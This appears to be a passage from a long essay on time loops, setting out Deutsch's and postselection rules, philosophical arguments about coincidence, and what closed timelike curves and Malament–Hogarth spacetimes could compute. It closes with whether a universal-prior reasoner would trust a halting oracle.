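The messages that enter the loop must have the same probabilities as the messages that come out of it. Mathematicians call such a distribution stationary, and at least one always exists. If we send any distribution around the loop many times and average the results, one more trip changes the average by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of trips grows. Deutsch used this argument to prove that a consistent quantum state always exists too.

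The flip loop has no consistent history, but it has a stationary distribution, in which 0 and 1 each arrive half the time. For the copy loop, every distribution is stationary, so Deutsch needed a way to choose one. He proposed the distribution with the greatest entropy, which here means the most evenly spread one, so 0 and 1 again get probability 1/2 each. His reason was that knowledge should not come from nowhere. If a traveller learns a proof from a mathematician's publication, then goes back and shows it to the mathematician, who publishes it, nobody ever thought of the proof. A loop with the greatest entropy should contain no such knowledge, though Deutsch admitted that nobody has an exact measure of knowledge. He regarded the entropy rule as a testable physical proposition.

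Postselection keeps the demand for a single consistent history, and works as if nature did the following:

1. Choose at random what arrives from the future, with every possibility equally likely.
2. Let events run forward by the ordinary laws and chances until something goes back.
3. Discard the run unless what goes back is the same as what arrived.

The probability that x arrives is then T(x → x) divided by the sum of T(z → z) over all z. If the laws are deterministic, postselection gives every consistent history the same weight, as equal weighting does. If the laws involve chance, postselection gives more weight to histories with higher ordinary chances. No runs of a perfect flip loop survive postselection, so such a loop cannot occur, as Novikov's principle requires.

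### A gun that misfires

Suppose someone plans to go back an hour and shoot out the controls of the time machine before their younger self leaves. The gun misfires with probability 0.01. If the gun works, nobody makes the trip. If it misfires, or if nobody arrives with a gun, the younger self leaves on schedule.

Let p be the probability that a traveller arrives. Someone leaves if nobody arrived, which has probability 1 − p, or if a traveller arrived and the gun misfired, which has probability 0.01p. Deutsch's rule requires these two probabilities to add up to p, so p = 1/1.99, or about 50.3%. When a traveller arrives, the gun misfires 1% of the time, the usual rate for guns of its kind.

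Postselection discards the runs in which nobody arrives, because someone then leaves, and those in which a traveller arrives and the gun works, because nobody then leaves. In every remaining run a traveller arrives and the gun misfires, so a misfire is certain under postselection, and a single successful shot would rule it out. Once the traveller has arrived, seeing the gun misfire favours postselection over Deutsch's rule by 100 to 1. If the arrival, which postselection also makes certain, is counted as evidence too, the ratio is 199 to 1.

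Equal weighting also makes the misfire certain, because only one history is consistent. To separate it from postselection, suppose the traveller may also slip and miss, with an independent probability of 0.001. The rules then give these probabilities once a traveller has arrived:

| What happens | Equal weighting | Deutsch's rule | Postselection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gun misfires | 33.3% | 1.0% | 90.9% |
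| The traveller slips | 33.3% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Both | 33.3% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| The shot succeeds | 0 | 98.9% | 0 |

Postselection can also affect events before the loop begins. Suppose the traveller first tosses a fair coin, makes the attempt with the original gun if it lands heads, and stays at home if it lands tails. Half of the runs with tails survive, those in which nobody arrives. Only one in 200 of the runs with heads survives, because a traveller must arrive and the gun must misfire. The coin therefore lands tails about 99% of the time, and the traveller usually stays at home. Under Deutsch's rule the coin stays fair. He proved that under this rule, a future time loop does not restrict what can happen before it.

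The rules also give different predictions for the box in the second section, which prints the result of the next morning's coin toss. Postselection discards every run in which the printout is wrong, so the box is always right. Under Deutsch's rule, whatever comes out of the loop is independent of everything outside it at that moment. *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) points out that a traveller's memories of the future would then be invalid. If the toss is truly random, the printout is independent of it, and the box is right only half the time. The 67 correct printouts that brought the odds to 3 : 2 would therefore support a loop with a single history, but not Deutsch's kind of loop.

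### What the photon experiments simulated

Physicists can carry out postselection in a laboratory using quantum teleportation. Alice wants to transfer the unknown state of a particle to Bob. They share a pair of entangled particles, which have a joint state although neither has a complete state of its own. Alice measures her original particle together with her half of the pair and gets one of four results. After three of them, Bob has to adjust his particle to give it the right state. After the fourth he doesn't have to, so in a sense he had the state before Alice sent it. He can't exploit this, because nobody can control which result Alice gets.

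Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010), in *Closed timelike curves via post-selection*, proposed that a time loop behaves like quantum teleportation in which the measurement always gives the same one of its four possible results. They illustrated this with single photons, each carrying two quantum bits. The photon's polarization represented the traveller going forward in time, and its path represented the traveller going back. The experimenters first entangled the two. A rotatable plate, which they called a quantum gun, could then flip the polarization with adjustable accuracy. Two further bits recorded the polarization before and after the gun. The experimenters kept only the runs in which a final measurement found polarization and path in their original joint state.

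The photon survived in those runs. The measured probability that the two records disagreed, which would have meant a successful shot, was 0.01 ± 0.04. As the researchers made the gun more accurate, they had to discard more of the runs.

Every photon moved forward in time through the apparatus, and the experimenters chose which runs to count. *Nonclassical advantage in metrology established via quantum simulations* (2022) applies simulated loops of this kind to precise measurement. Ordinary quantum mechanics predicts the same results whether or not time loops exist, so these experiments are not evidence that loops exist or that real ones would follow the postselection rule. Lloyd and colleagues state that nobody has observed a closed timelike curve in nature.

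Without a real loop to test, the choice between the rules has to be made on theoretical grounds. Deutsch argued that his condition is the correct one for unmodified quantum mechanics, by which he meant Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, where every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. On this view, a traveller who prevents their own trip came from another branch, where nobody prevented it. Dunlap (2015), in *The Metaphysics of D-CTCs*, replies that Deutsch's model depends on structures that go well beyond quantum theory. According to *Lectures on Faster-than-Light Travel and Time Travel*, both rules conflict with standard quantum mechanics, because neither preserves its usual law for how states change. The success of quantum mechanics is therefore not a strong reason to believe either rule.

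Lloyd and colleagues prefer postselection, partly because it needs no separate entropy rule. Postselection also agrees with earlier calculations that sum over all of a particle's possible paths. *Quantum state tomography on closed timelike curves using weak measurements* (2024) notes that it also doesn't require a definite state for the system inside the loop. Lloyd and colleagues still concluded that current knowledge can't settle the matter. A reasoner should divide its prior between the two rules, perhaps giving somewhat more to postselection because it needs fewer assumptions.

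### Mellor's clash between chances and frequencies

Some philosophers have argued that the probabilities in a causal loop make such loops impossible. The British philosopher Hugh Mellor did so in his book *Real Time II*. Wong (2025), in *On Coincidence in Causal Loops*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, sets out the argument for a loop of two events, A and B, each of which makes the other more likely. B has a chance of 3/5 if A happens and 1/5 if it doesn't. A has a chance of 1/2 if B happens and 1/4 if it doesn't. Mellor assumed that the frequencies in a long series of such loops would match these chances. If a and b are the frequencies of A and B, then

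a = b/2 + (1 − b)/4

b = 3a/5 + (1 − a)/5

As Wong presents it, the argument starts from the assumption that a is 1/2. The second equation then makes b equal to 2/5, and the first makes a equal to 7/20, which contradicts the assumption. But this rules out only 1/2 as the value of a. Both equations hold if a and b are both 1/3.

A stronger version of the clash remains after this correction. If A happens in 1/3 of the loops and B happens in 3/5 of those, the two happen together in 1/5 of all loops. If B happens in 1/3 of the loops and A happens in half of those, they happen together in 1/6 of all loops. No series of single histories can satisfy both sets of frequencies.

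Deutsch's rule avoids the problem by allowing more than one history. Mellor's two equations are the condition for a distribution to be stationary, so the rule's stationary distribution gives A and B a probability of 1/3 each. The A that causes B and the A that B causes can be in different branches, so they don't have to match.

Postselection keeps single histories but lets the frequencies differ from the chances. A history's weight is the chance of B's outcome given A's, multiplied by the chance of A's outcome given B's. The weight is 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10 if both events happen, 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 if neither does, and 1/10 for each event happening alone. Dividing by the total weight, 11/10, gives probabilities of 3/11 for both events, 6/11 for neither and 1/11 for each alone. B therefore accompanies A three times in four, without contradiction, although its chance given A is only 3/5.

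The philosopher Joseph Berkovitz gave a similar reply in 2001. As Wong explains it, frequencies should match chances only in an unbiased sample, and the events in a causal loop form a biased sample. Suppose A gives B a 2/3 chance of occurring, B always causes C, and C always causes A. In such a loop, every A comes with a B, because otherwise the loop would not have closed.

Wong works out a milder case, in which a time traveller has a 50% chance of suggesting the name Ben to a couple, and a friend has an independent 30% chance. If either suggestion is enough, the couple choose the name 65% of the time, and the traveller suggested it in about 77% of those cases. The 77% is an ordinary conditional probability. Postselection conditions on a loop closing in the same way, which supports Berkovitz's view that the mismatch is harmless.

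Mellor's argument therefore justifies a prior of zero only for a description that no world could fit, one that combines single histories with frequencies that match all four chances. It gives no reason to lower the probability of loops that follow Deutsch's rule or postselection.

### Are loops too full of coincidences?

In 1976, David Lewis described a man, Tim, who travels back to 1920 and tries to shoot his grandfather. Tim is a practised shot with a good rifle, but he will fail because his grandfather died in bed in 1957. According to *Time Travel*, Lewis held that such a traveller could still have something like ordinary abilities. Something commonplace, such as a jammed gun or a slip on a banana peel, would stop Tim.

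Nikk Effingham's book *Time Travel: Probability and Impossibility* (2020) bears on how probable such a failure is. Wong reports that Effingham holds that an event can have a positive chance even if it is impossible. In Wong's example, someone finds a coin lying heads up and tosses it, and the coin then travels back in time to become the one they found. The toss has a 1/2 chance of landing tails because chance depends on the physical process, even though tails would contradict the past. Someone who saw the coin lying heads up should nevertheless be certain of heads. A reasoner that used the chance of 1/2 as its likelihood would ignore what it already knows about the outcome.

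Paul Horwich argued in *Asymmetries in Time* (1987) that mishaps like Tim's count against time travel. If people regularly visited their local past, some would try to prevent their own trips. They would all fail, and their failures would form an endless string of improbable coincidences. We have good empirical reason to think such coincidences don't happen, so Horwich concluded that this kind of travel doesn't either. *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument* (Ismael 2003) quotes Huw Price's stronger statement that time travel "can be made to imply propositions of arbitrarily low probability".

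Suppose a hundred travellers make the attempt, each with a gun that misfires with probability 0.01. In a world without loops, all the guns misfire with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. A hypothesis cannot be more probable than something it implies, so Price's inference may seem to lower the probability of time travel to 10⁻²⁰⁰, and further with more travellers.

The argument for the bound is mistaken because it gives a hundred misfires a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, which assumes that there are no loops. If there are a hundred such loops and postselection is correct, the misfires are certain. A reasoner that gives this case a probability of 10⁻²⁰ must therefore give the misfires at least that probability. Even if the bound were right, it would apply only to worlds in which many people make such attempts.

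Nicholas Smith made a related objection in 1997, which Wong recounts. If someone had rolled ten tomatoes across Sydney's Parramatta Road long ago, even one squashed tomato would have been a coincidence, but with today's traffic it would be no coincidence if all ten were squashed. We can learn little from one setting about how often something happens in a very different one. Smith is right, so Horwich's evidence applies only to places like those we have observed.

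Horwich also had a more general reason for calling the coincidences improbable. In Phil Dowe's reconstruction, which Wong follows, when two kinds of event tend to occur together, normally either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause. A traveller's attempt and the slip that foils it are linked only by a later fact, that the victim survives to make the trip possible. We never see correlations of this kind. Wong accepts that the correlation would be real and unlike any we know, but agrees with Smith that this doesn't make time travel improbable in general. The absence of such correlations is still evidence against frequent time travel in our part of the world, since frequent travel should have produced some.

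To make the correlation easier to examine, Ismael used a machine that the philosopher John Earman devised. A rocket fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on only if a sensor detects the probe's return. If everything works, the rocket fires if and only if it doesn't fire, so something must always go wrong. This alone is no more mysterious than the fact that all failed phone calls fail, because a "self-defeating launch" is by definition one that cannot fully succeed.

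Ismael then added a button in another room that overrides the safety switch. When the button is pressed, the loop is open and the rocket usually works. When it is released, some part malfunctions every time, though each malfunction has ordinary causes unrelated to the button. The match between the malfunctions and the button's position now looks like a true coincidence. Ismael answers that a malfunction is a necessary condition for a launch on a closed loop, and a released button is a sign that the loop is closed. When we infer the malfunction from the launch and the button, we infer a necessary condition from its result, as we do whenever we infer a past cause, except that this condition may lie in the future.

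The answer explains why the correlation would hold in a world with loops, so the correlation is no objection to including such worlds in the prior, but the answer doesn't show how probable those worlds are.

Bayes's rule uses the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to observations after they have been scaled to add up to 1. In the first misfire example, only one run in 200 survives postselection, but this small total before scaling is not an observation, so it is not evidence against the time-loop hypothesis. A commenter on *Causal Universes* who had considered giving weights to histories was unsure how to update because different weighting schemes have different totals, but scaling removes that difference. A small total could lower the prior if worlds really came about by trial and error, with most of the trials discarded, but that is an extra assumption. The coincidence argument thus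 supports a low probability for frequent time travel near us, but gives no reason for a prior of zero.

### Evidence for living with time loops

Ismael's rocket could supply strong evidence for a time loop with a single history. Suppose the rocket malfunctions in 1% of launches when the button is pressed. If ten launches with the button released all malfunctioned, each would favour such a loop over ordinary bad luck by 100 to 1, and all ten together by 10²⁰ to 1. That would be enough to raise a prior of 10⁻²⁰ to about even odds with bad luck.

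But faulty wiring in the button would explain the same results and is far more probable to begin with. To rule it out, the experimenters could set the button's position by a random draw at the last moment, then check whether malfunctions that began before the draw depend on its result. Bad wiring could not cause such a dependence. They should also record the draws, because under postselection a draw would seldom lead to the button being released. The coin toss that determines whether to attempt the shooting provides a simple version of this test. The coin would land tails 99% of the time under postselection, so ten tails in a row would favour postselection over a fair coin by about 900 to 1.

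If a time loop follows Deutsch's rule and a traveller's gun never misfires, an outside observer has a 50% chance of finding two versions of the traveller at the end and a 50% chance of finding none. In a world with a single consistent history, the observer always finds exactly one. Deutsch thought this difference could test the many-worlds interpretation, because he believed every other version of quantum theory also predicted exactly one.

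Every such test has to count all the attempts. The photon experiment shows that people can reproduce the statistics of a time loop by discarding runs, so a laboratory that left out its failures could appear to have a time loop. It is easy to get a few correct predictions this way but very hard to get a long series, because correctly guessing 67 coin tosses in a row would take about 10²⁰ attempts.

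Someone could also fake the box's predictions by controlling the coin so that the printout determines how it lands. To guard against this, the experimenters could wait until the box has printed its result, then choose a source for the "toss" that nobody near the box can influence.

A simulated world is harder to rule out. One commenter on *Causal Universes* argued that if anything like the magic in the Harry Potter novels were real, that would be substantial evidence that someone had designed or simulated the world. Whoever runs a simulation could fake a time loop, but could also fake countless other strange events, so "We live in a simulation" gives any particular pattern of evidence much less probability than a time-loop hypothesis that predicts exactly that pattern. The exception is a simulation whose program enforces the loop's own laws, which no evidence could distinguish from a real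 loop.

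## What time loops and exotic spacetimes could compute

Anyone with a stable time loop could use its consistency to solve hard problems. If the loop could solve problems that no program can, its world might be uncomputable, and the universal prior would then leave it out.

Suppose a safe opens only with the right 100-bit code. There are 2¹⁰⁰ codes, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so a computer that tried a billion a second could take 40 trillion years. A machine with a time loop needs to test only one code:

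1. Receive a code from the future.
2. Test it on the safe.
3. If it works, send the same code back. Otherwise send back the next code in numerical order, returning to the first after the last.

In a consistent history, the code that arrives is the same code that goes back, so it must be the right one. Deutsch's rule, which requires only stable probabilities, gives the same result. Probability moves from each wrong code to the next until it reaches the right one, where it stays.

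If no code opens the safe, something must malfunction in a world with a single history, as with Ismael's rocket. Under Deutsch's rule, all the codes are equally likely to arrive, and whichever one does will fail. If a working code existed, it would have arrived, so the failure shows that none exists.

The method works for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a route through a network that visits each point exactly once. These problems form a class called NP. Nobody knows whether an ordinary computer can also solve all of them quickly, a question known as P versus NP. Bacon's *Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves* showed that a quantum computer with time loops could efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP, even if each loop carried only one bit.

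In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) count all the computation done inside the loop, which for the safe is a single test. It may seem simpler to finish a long computation and send the answer back to before it began, but they object that this ignores what happens if the recipient then changes the input. They also doubt that a computation lasting 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years becomes feasible just because its answer arrives early.

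### How reliable the machine must be

A commenter on *Causal Universes* pointed out that the loop replaces an exponential running time with an equally extreme demand for reliability. Suppose the test gives the wrong verdict with probability e. A wrong code can now be part of a consistent history, in which the machine mistakes it for the right one and sends it back. Each such mistake is improbable, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 wrong codes. Postselection gives the right code a weight of 1 − e and each wrong code a weight of e, so the right code arrives with probability

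(1 − e) / [(1 − e) + (2¹⁰⁰ − 1) × e]

Deutsch's rule leads to the same formula. For the probabilities to be stable, the same amount of probability must leave each code on every trip around the loop. The right code loses a fraction e of its probability and each wrong code loses a fraction 1 − e, so the right code must be (1 − e)/e times as probable as each wrong code.

If the machine's chance of a mistake per test, e, is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹), the probability of the right code is about 1/2. If the machine makes one mistake in 10²⁰ tests, a wrong code is about 13 billion times as likely to arrive as the right one.

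Aaronson and Watrous reply that error correction can make the error rate exponentially small. Suppose a machine errs once in a thousand tests, but it tests each code 25 times and follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is about 5 × 10⁻³³, and the right code arrives more than 99% of the time.

This reply works only for independent errors. If there is one chance in 10²⁰ that a power surge reverses the machine's final result, repeating the test doesn't help, and a wrong code is again billions of times as likely as the right one. A time loop therefore makes even very rare accidents the most likely outcomes, unless their total probability is well below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

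*Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) describes Deutsch's view that if time loops exist, we should assume that consistent hardware failures, such as melted circuit boards, would keep them from solving hard problems. The paper treats this as an open question about physics, which depends on whether the laws let a computer control everything that travels around the loop, or whether there is always a consistent physical state that has no meaning in the computation.

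### Loops of limited size

If the machine is reliable, Deutsch's rule lets it do more than search. Aaronson and Watrous considered loops of polynomial size, in which the numbers of bits and steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They proved that computers with such loops can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One is determining whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n-by-n Go board. PSPACE contains all of NP, and researchers believe it is considerably larger.

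To solve such a problem, the loop carries a snapshot of an ordinary computation, including a clock that counts its steps, together with one answer bit. The machine follows two rules:

- If the snapshot shows an unfinished computation, send back the next snapshot with the same answer bit.
- If it shows a finished computation, send back the first snapshot, with the answer bit set to 1 for yes or 0 for no.

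Suppose the computation has four snapshots and its answer is yes. A message with answer bit 1 passes through all four snapshots and returns to the first with its bit unchanged. A message with answer bit 0 also reaches the fourth snapshot, but then its bit changes to 1 and never changes back. Under Deutsch's rule, messages with a 0 therefore have probability zero and the four snapshots with a 1 have probability 1/4 each, so the answer bit is correct whichever snapshot arrives. The same would be true of a computation with a trillion snapshots, although the machine carries out only one step of it.

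This construction fails in a world with a single history, because the clock makes every snapshot different from the next. Aaronson and colleagues note that a loop of polynomial size that must always have a single consistent message can solve only problems whose yes and no answers both have proofs that are quick to check.

Aaronson and Watrous show that these loops can't solve anything outside PSPACE by explaining how an ordinary computer can predict them. The computer starts with any message of p bits and applies the machine's rule 2ᵖ times. Since there are only 2ᵖ possible messages, it must have entered a cycle by then, and every message in a cycle gives the loop's answer. This may take exponentially long, but the computer has to store only the current message and a counter.

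If the machine is a quantum computer, the message is a quantum state, and applying the rule repeatedly may never return it exactly to an earlier state. Aaronson and Watrous instead take the long-run average of these states, which the rule leaves unchanged. They show that an ordinary computer can calculate this average in polynomial memory, even though the matrices are exponentially large. Quantum computers with time loops would thus be no more powerful than ordinary computers with time loops.

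Postselected loops are probably weaker. They would let a quantum computer solve the problems in a class called PP, such as deciding whether more than half of all candidates pass a test. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), researchers believe PP is larger than NP but smaller than PSPACE. A program with enough time can solve every problem in these classes, so loops of limited size would give answers sooner but wouldn't solve any uncomputable problems.

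### Loops of unlimited size

Aaronson and colleagues removed the limit on the length of the message. Some loops then have no stable probabilities at all. If a machine adds 1 to whatever whole number arrives, for example, probability drifts towards larger numbers forever. The researchers therefore considered only loops that do have stable probabilities, and found one that solves the halting problem. To determine whether a program P halts, the loop carries a record of P's first steps, and the machine works as follows:

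1. If the record shows P halting, send it back unchanged.
2. If the record is correct but P has not halted yet, toss a fair coin. On heads, add the next step to the record and send it back. On tails, send back an empty record.
3. If the record contains a mistake, send back an empty record.

If P halts, probability collects on the complete record and never leaves it, so that record is certain to arrive. If P never halts, an empty record arrives with probability 1/2, a one-step record with probability 1/4, a two-step record with probability 1/8, and so on. Anyone who receives an unfinished record, even an empty one, can therefore conclude that P runs forever. Running P on an ordinary computer could never establish this.

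A single loop can also carry several records and answer a series of halting questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers. It can therefore solve any problem that is Turing-reducible to the halting problem, meaning any problem that a program with a halting oracle could solve.

Aaronson and colleagues proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers could do more than this with Deutsch's loops. They showed how a program with a halting oracle can predict any such loop. The program goes through a list of approximate probability distributions for the message and uses the oracle to check whether repeated trips around the loop would ever move each one noticeably from where it started. This is a halting question, because an ordinary program can simulate the trips and stop when it detects such a move. If a distribution never moves far, a truly stable one lies close to it and gives the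 same answer. These loops therefore can't decide halting for programs that have a halting oracle themselves.

Accidents are an even greater problem here than for the safe. Suppose every trip has some fixed chance of an accident that sends back an empty record. An ordinary computer could approximate the loop's probabilities by simulating only the trips since the last accident, because very long stretches without one are too rare to matter. The loop therefore can't solve the halting problem, however small the chance of an accident is. If that chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a program that halts after 100 steps will appear to run forever about two times in three. To work for every program, the machine would have to become more reliable as the records grew longer.

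The power of postselected loops depends on what happens to runs that never end. If every run has to end, these loops solve only computable problems, even with messages of unlimited length. An ordinary program can search for one run that survives, and that run's probability is a lower bound on the total probability of all surviving runs. The program then simulates the loop until the unfinished runs are too improbable to change the answer.

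If postselection also discards runs that never end, the halting problem becomes easy. To decide whether a program P halts, the machine immediately answers "no" with probability 1%. Otherwise it runs P and answers "yes" if P halts. If P never halts, only the runs that end in "no" survive, whereas if P halts, 99% of the surviving runs end in "yes". Aaronson and colleagues proved that postselected loops are still weaker than Deutsch's. They solve only the problems that a program could solve by submitting all its questions to a halting oracle before seeing any answers.

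### Endless computations without time loops

General relativity may offer another way to solve the halting problem. Clocks that take different paths between the same two events can measure different amounts of time, as the clocks at the wormhole's mouths did. In some spacetimes, one path goes on forever by its own clock, yet all of it lies in the past of a single event that an observer on another path can reach in a finite time. In *Forever is a Day*, Earman and Norton (1993) studied these worlds and named them Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth.

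Hogarth (1994), in *Non-Turing Computers and Non-Turing Computability*, explains how an observer could use a Malament-Hogarth spacetime to learn whether a program halts. A computer on the endless path runs the program and signals if it halts. If no signal has come by the time the observer reaches the special event, the program never halts. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, use the same idea to test whether the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. The computer derives one theorem after another and signals if it finds a contradiction. An observer in such a world could therefore tell consistent axioms from inconsistent ones, which no program can do.

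Hogarth also describes spacetimes more powerful than a halting oracle. One endless computation can settle whether every whole number has some property, if a program can check the property for each number. A statement such as "for every x there is a y that meets this condition" may need a separate endless computation for each x. Hogarth therefore imagines an endless string of Malament–Hogarth regions, all in the past of one event. A computer in each region tests one value of x, and the first to find a failure signals the observer. Nesting these strings inside one another gives a spacetime in which an observer could settle every statement of arithmetic.

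Hogarth's example of the last kind is artificial, but Etesi and Németi use a rotating black hole, which has an outer and an inner horizon. The computer orbits outside the hole forever. The observer falls through the outer horizon and reaches the inner one after a finite time, by which point every signal the computer ever sends has arrived. An electrically charged black hole would also work, but one with neither charge nor rotation would not, because the observer would hit the singularity before the later signals reached them. In *Malament-Hogarth Machines*, Manchak argues that general relativity even allows a machine that would create a suitable spacetime.

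Light from the computer gains energy without limit as the observer approaches the inner horizon, so a steady beam would deliver infinite energy. Etesi and Németi reply that the computer needs to send only one short signal. They also cite Amos Ori's calculation that tidal forces at the inner horizon of a black hole ten million times as massive as the sun would stretch the observer by less than one part in 10⁵⁵. A harder problem is that later signals arrive compressed into ever shorter times, which may eventually be too short for any physical clock to measure. Etesi and Németi accept that this compression or the slow evaporation of black holes could defeat their plan once we take quantum theory into account.

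Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent a computer orbiting a black hole from running forever. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature can keep it from evaporating, but the computer will then eventually meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it. The computer's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand, but is always finite. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several other spacetimes, where the factor by which an observer can speed up a computation grows at most exponentially with the observer's own time.

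Their treatment of black holes relies on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, including one that no kind of charge can stop a black hole from evaporating, but the computer would need other implausible things too. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) points out that existing proposals for hypercomputers all involve something infinite, such as memory, speed or precision. A computer that had to run every possible program would need unlimited memory as well as unlimited time. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone in our universe could carry out the plan, but they don't show that a world with general relativity and no quantum effects is incoherent.

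### The physical Church–Turing thesis

A world in which someone could solve the halting problem would violate the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that no physical system can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) calls this thesis the default hypothesis in physics and computer science, but also an empirical claim, true under some laws of physics and false under others. If the thesis is true, it limits how quickly or slowly any physical process can grow.

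Defenders of Turing's definition of computability often point out that several independent definitions are equivalent to it. Hogarth replies that this is no evidence about physics, because all these definitions assume that nobody can complete infinitely many steps. He is right, so the case for the physical thesis has to come from physical arguments like Borsten and Kim's. Those arguments justify a high probability that our universe obeys the thesis, but not certainty.

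A world with Deutsch's loops obeys the thesis if the messages have a maximum length and the laws give all chances exactly, for example as fractions. A program can then calculate the probabilities for one loop after another, so the universal prior includes this world. The chances must be exact because a tiny difference can reverse the result. Aaronson and Watrous give the example of a bit that has a tiny chance of changing from 0 to 1 and no chance of changing back. However small the chance is, the bit is certain to end up as 1, or as 0 if we reverse the direction of the change.

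In a world with a single history, even if each loop carries only one bit, the laws may connect an endless series of loops so that no program can compute a consistent history, as in the tile example. If both the number of loops and the size of their messages are limited, and the rest of the world is computable, a program can search all the possible messages for a consistent history.

Not all loops with unlimited messages are uncomputable. Aaronson and colleagues prove that one of Deutsch's loops solves only computable problems if it has stable probabilities that involve finitely many messages, or if a program can compute an upper limit on the average message length. A loop that always has a single consistent message meets the first condition, and a program can find that message by trying one after another until one comes back unchanged.

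A working hypercomputer makes the observations in its world uncomputable only if it keeps giving answers forever. An observer who falls into a black hole and learns whether one program halts has gained a single bit, and some ordinary program outputs that bit. Some ordinary program also outputs a million such answers correctly, although it might have to be much longer.

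## Can a computable reasoner come to believe in a halting oracle?

A reasoner whose hypotheses are all programs never has to accept that a device is a halting oracle, however many correct answers the device gives. The computer engineer Wei Dai told a story about such a reasoner in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Aliens tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable, and offer to sell us boxes that each answer one halting question per hour. They give us a free sample, which nobody may open. Our scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistake. Many people want to buy a box, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. Its programmers gave it the universal prior, so it assigns halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes every correct answer to chance.

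Dai concluded that the universal prior fails to capture what we mean by learning from experience, since people would eventually believe the aliens. But the AI in the story has misunderstood its own prior. For most ways of questioning the box, the universal prior contains much better explanations than chance.

### Trusting the box

Yudkowsky defended the universal prior in a 2009 discussion that opened with Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He argued that the prior is meant to predict about as well as any computable reasoner, including one who thinks about uncomputable things, and that it does not assume a computable universe. If a physicist who believes in oracles is computable, some program in the mixture makes the same predictions, and the log-loss bound limits how much worse the universal prior can predict. Dai agreed that a computable person could not beat it in a prediction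 game.

A commenter on Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* applied this to the aliens. Suppose we ask the box about some programs and then run them. One strategy for predicting whether they halt is to give the programs the box classifies as never halting no chance of halting, and the others a small chance at every step. The strategy needs a fallback in case the box is wrong, but a program can carry it out, so the universal prior includes it.

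An ideal reasoner could also predict these runs by simulating the programs, without the box. A second box would show the value of trust more clearly. No program could predict all of either box's answers without seeing the other's, but the rule "the second box gives the same answer as the first" is short and computable, so a reasoner with the universal prior would soon learn it and expect the boxes to keep agreeing.

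Dai wondered whether a person with a hypercomputer could outpredict the universal prior. That could happen if only the person saw the hypercomputer's output. If the reasoner saw it too, its mixture would include every computable rule for using that output.

### What a million answers cost

The universal prior can even predict the first box's answers fairly well. Suppose we number all programs and ask about them in order. A program can reconstruct the first n answers from just two numbers, n itself and the number k of those n programs that halt:

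1. Run all n programs in parallel.
2. Whenever one halts, record the answer "halts" for it.
3. Once k of them have halted, record "never halts" for all the others.

For a million programs, k takes about 20 bits. The whole program also includes a description of n and a constant number of bits for the instructions. If the instructions take 500 bits, its length is roughly 530 bits, and the universal prior's total log loss on the million answers can't exceed that. Treating the answers as fair coin tosses would give a log loss of a million bits. Doubling the number of answers adds about one bit to the program's length.

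This result is known as Barzdins's lemma, after the Latvian mathematician Janis Barzdins, who published a version of it in 1968. As Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) state it in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, a program given n needs at most log₂ n bits, plus a constant, to print the first n answers. The usual textbook source is Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*. Kummer proved in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* that a program not given n can need about 2 log₂ n bits.

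That higher figure applies to a program that must print exactly n answers and stop. A predictor doesn't need to be given the length of the list. Péter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) define a measure for this case, the length of the shortest program that gives the right answer for every number up to n. When n is a million, such a program can round n up to 2²⁰ and store only the exponent, which takes about 9 bits.

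We can now correct the AI's verdict in Dai's story. At one question per hour, a thousand answers take six weeks. If we ask the questions in order, a program of about 520 bits accounts for all the answers, whereas encoding them as chance takes 1,000 bits. The odds against chance are therefore more than 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1, and the AI would conclude that some finite program was producing the answers. It would sometimes have to switch to another program as the list grew, but over a million answers it would give the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most 530 times.

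Other questions make the box much harder to predict. Chaitin's halting probability, usually written Ω, is the probability that a self-delimiting program made of random bits halts. Its first n binary digits are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. We run all programs in parallel, adding 2^−k to a total whenever a k-bit program halts, until the total reaches the number given by those digits. No program of up to n bits can halt after that, because it would push the total above Ω.

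Twenty digits of Ω thus give about as much information as a million halting answers listed in order. The digits contain no such redundancy, so if a box printed them, the probability that the universal prior assigns to its output would roughly halve with each digit. Li and Vitányi give a precise bound in *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*. Even a program that is given n needs at least n − log₂ n − 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, less a constant, to print the first n digits. For a million digits, the bound is a million bits minus about 29 and the constant.

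The aliens' box could supply these digits too, because "Does the total weight of the halting programs ever exceed this fraction?" is a halting question. The digits would look like coin tosses to an AI with the universal prior, but it could learn to use them to predict other programs.

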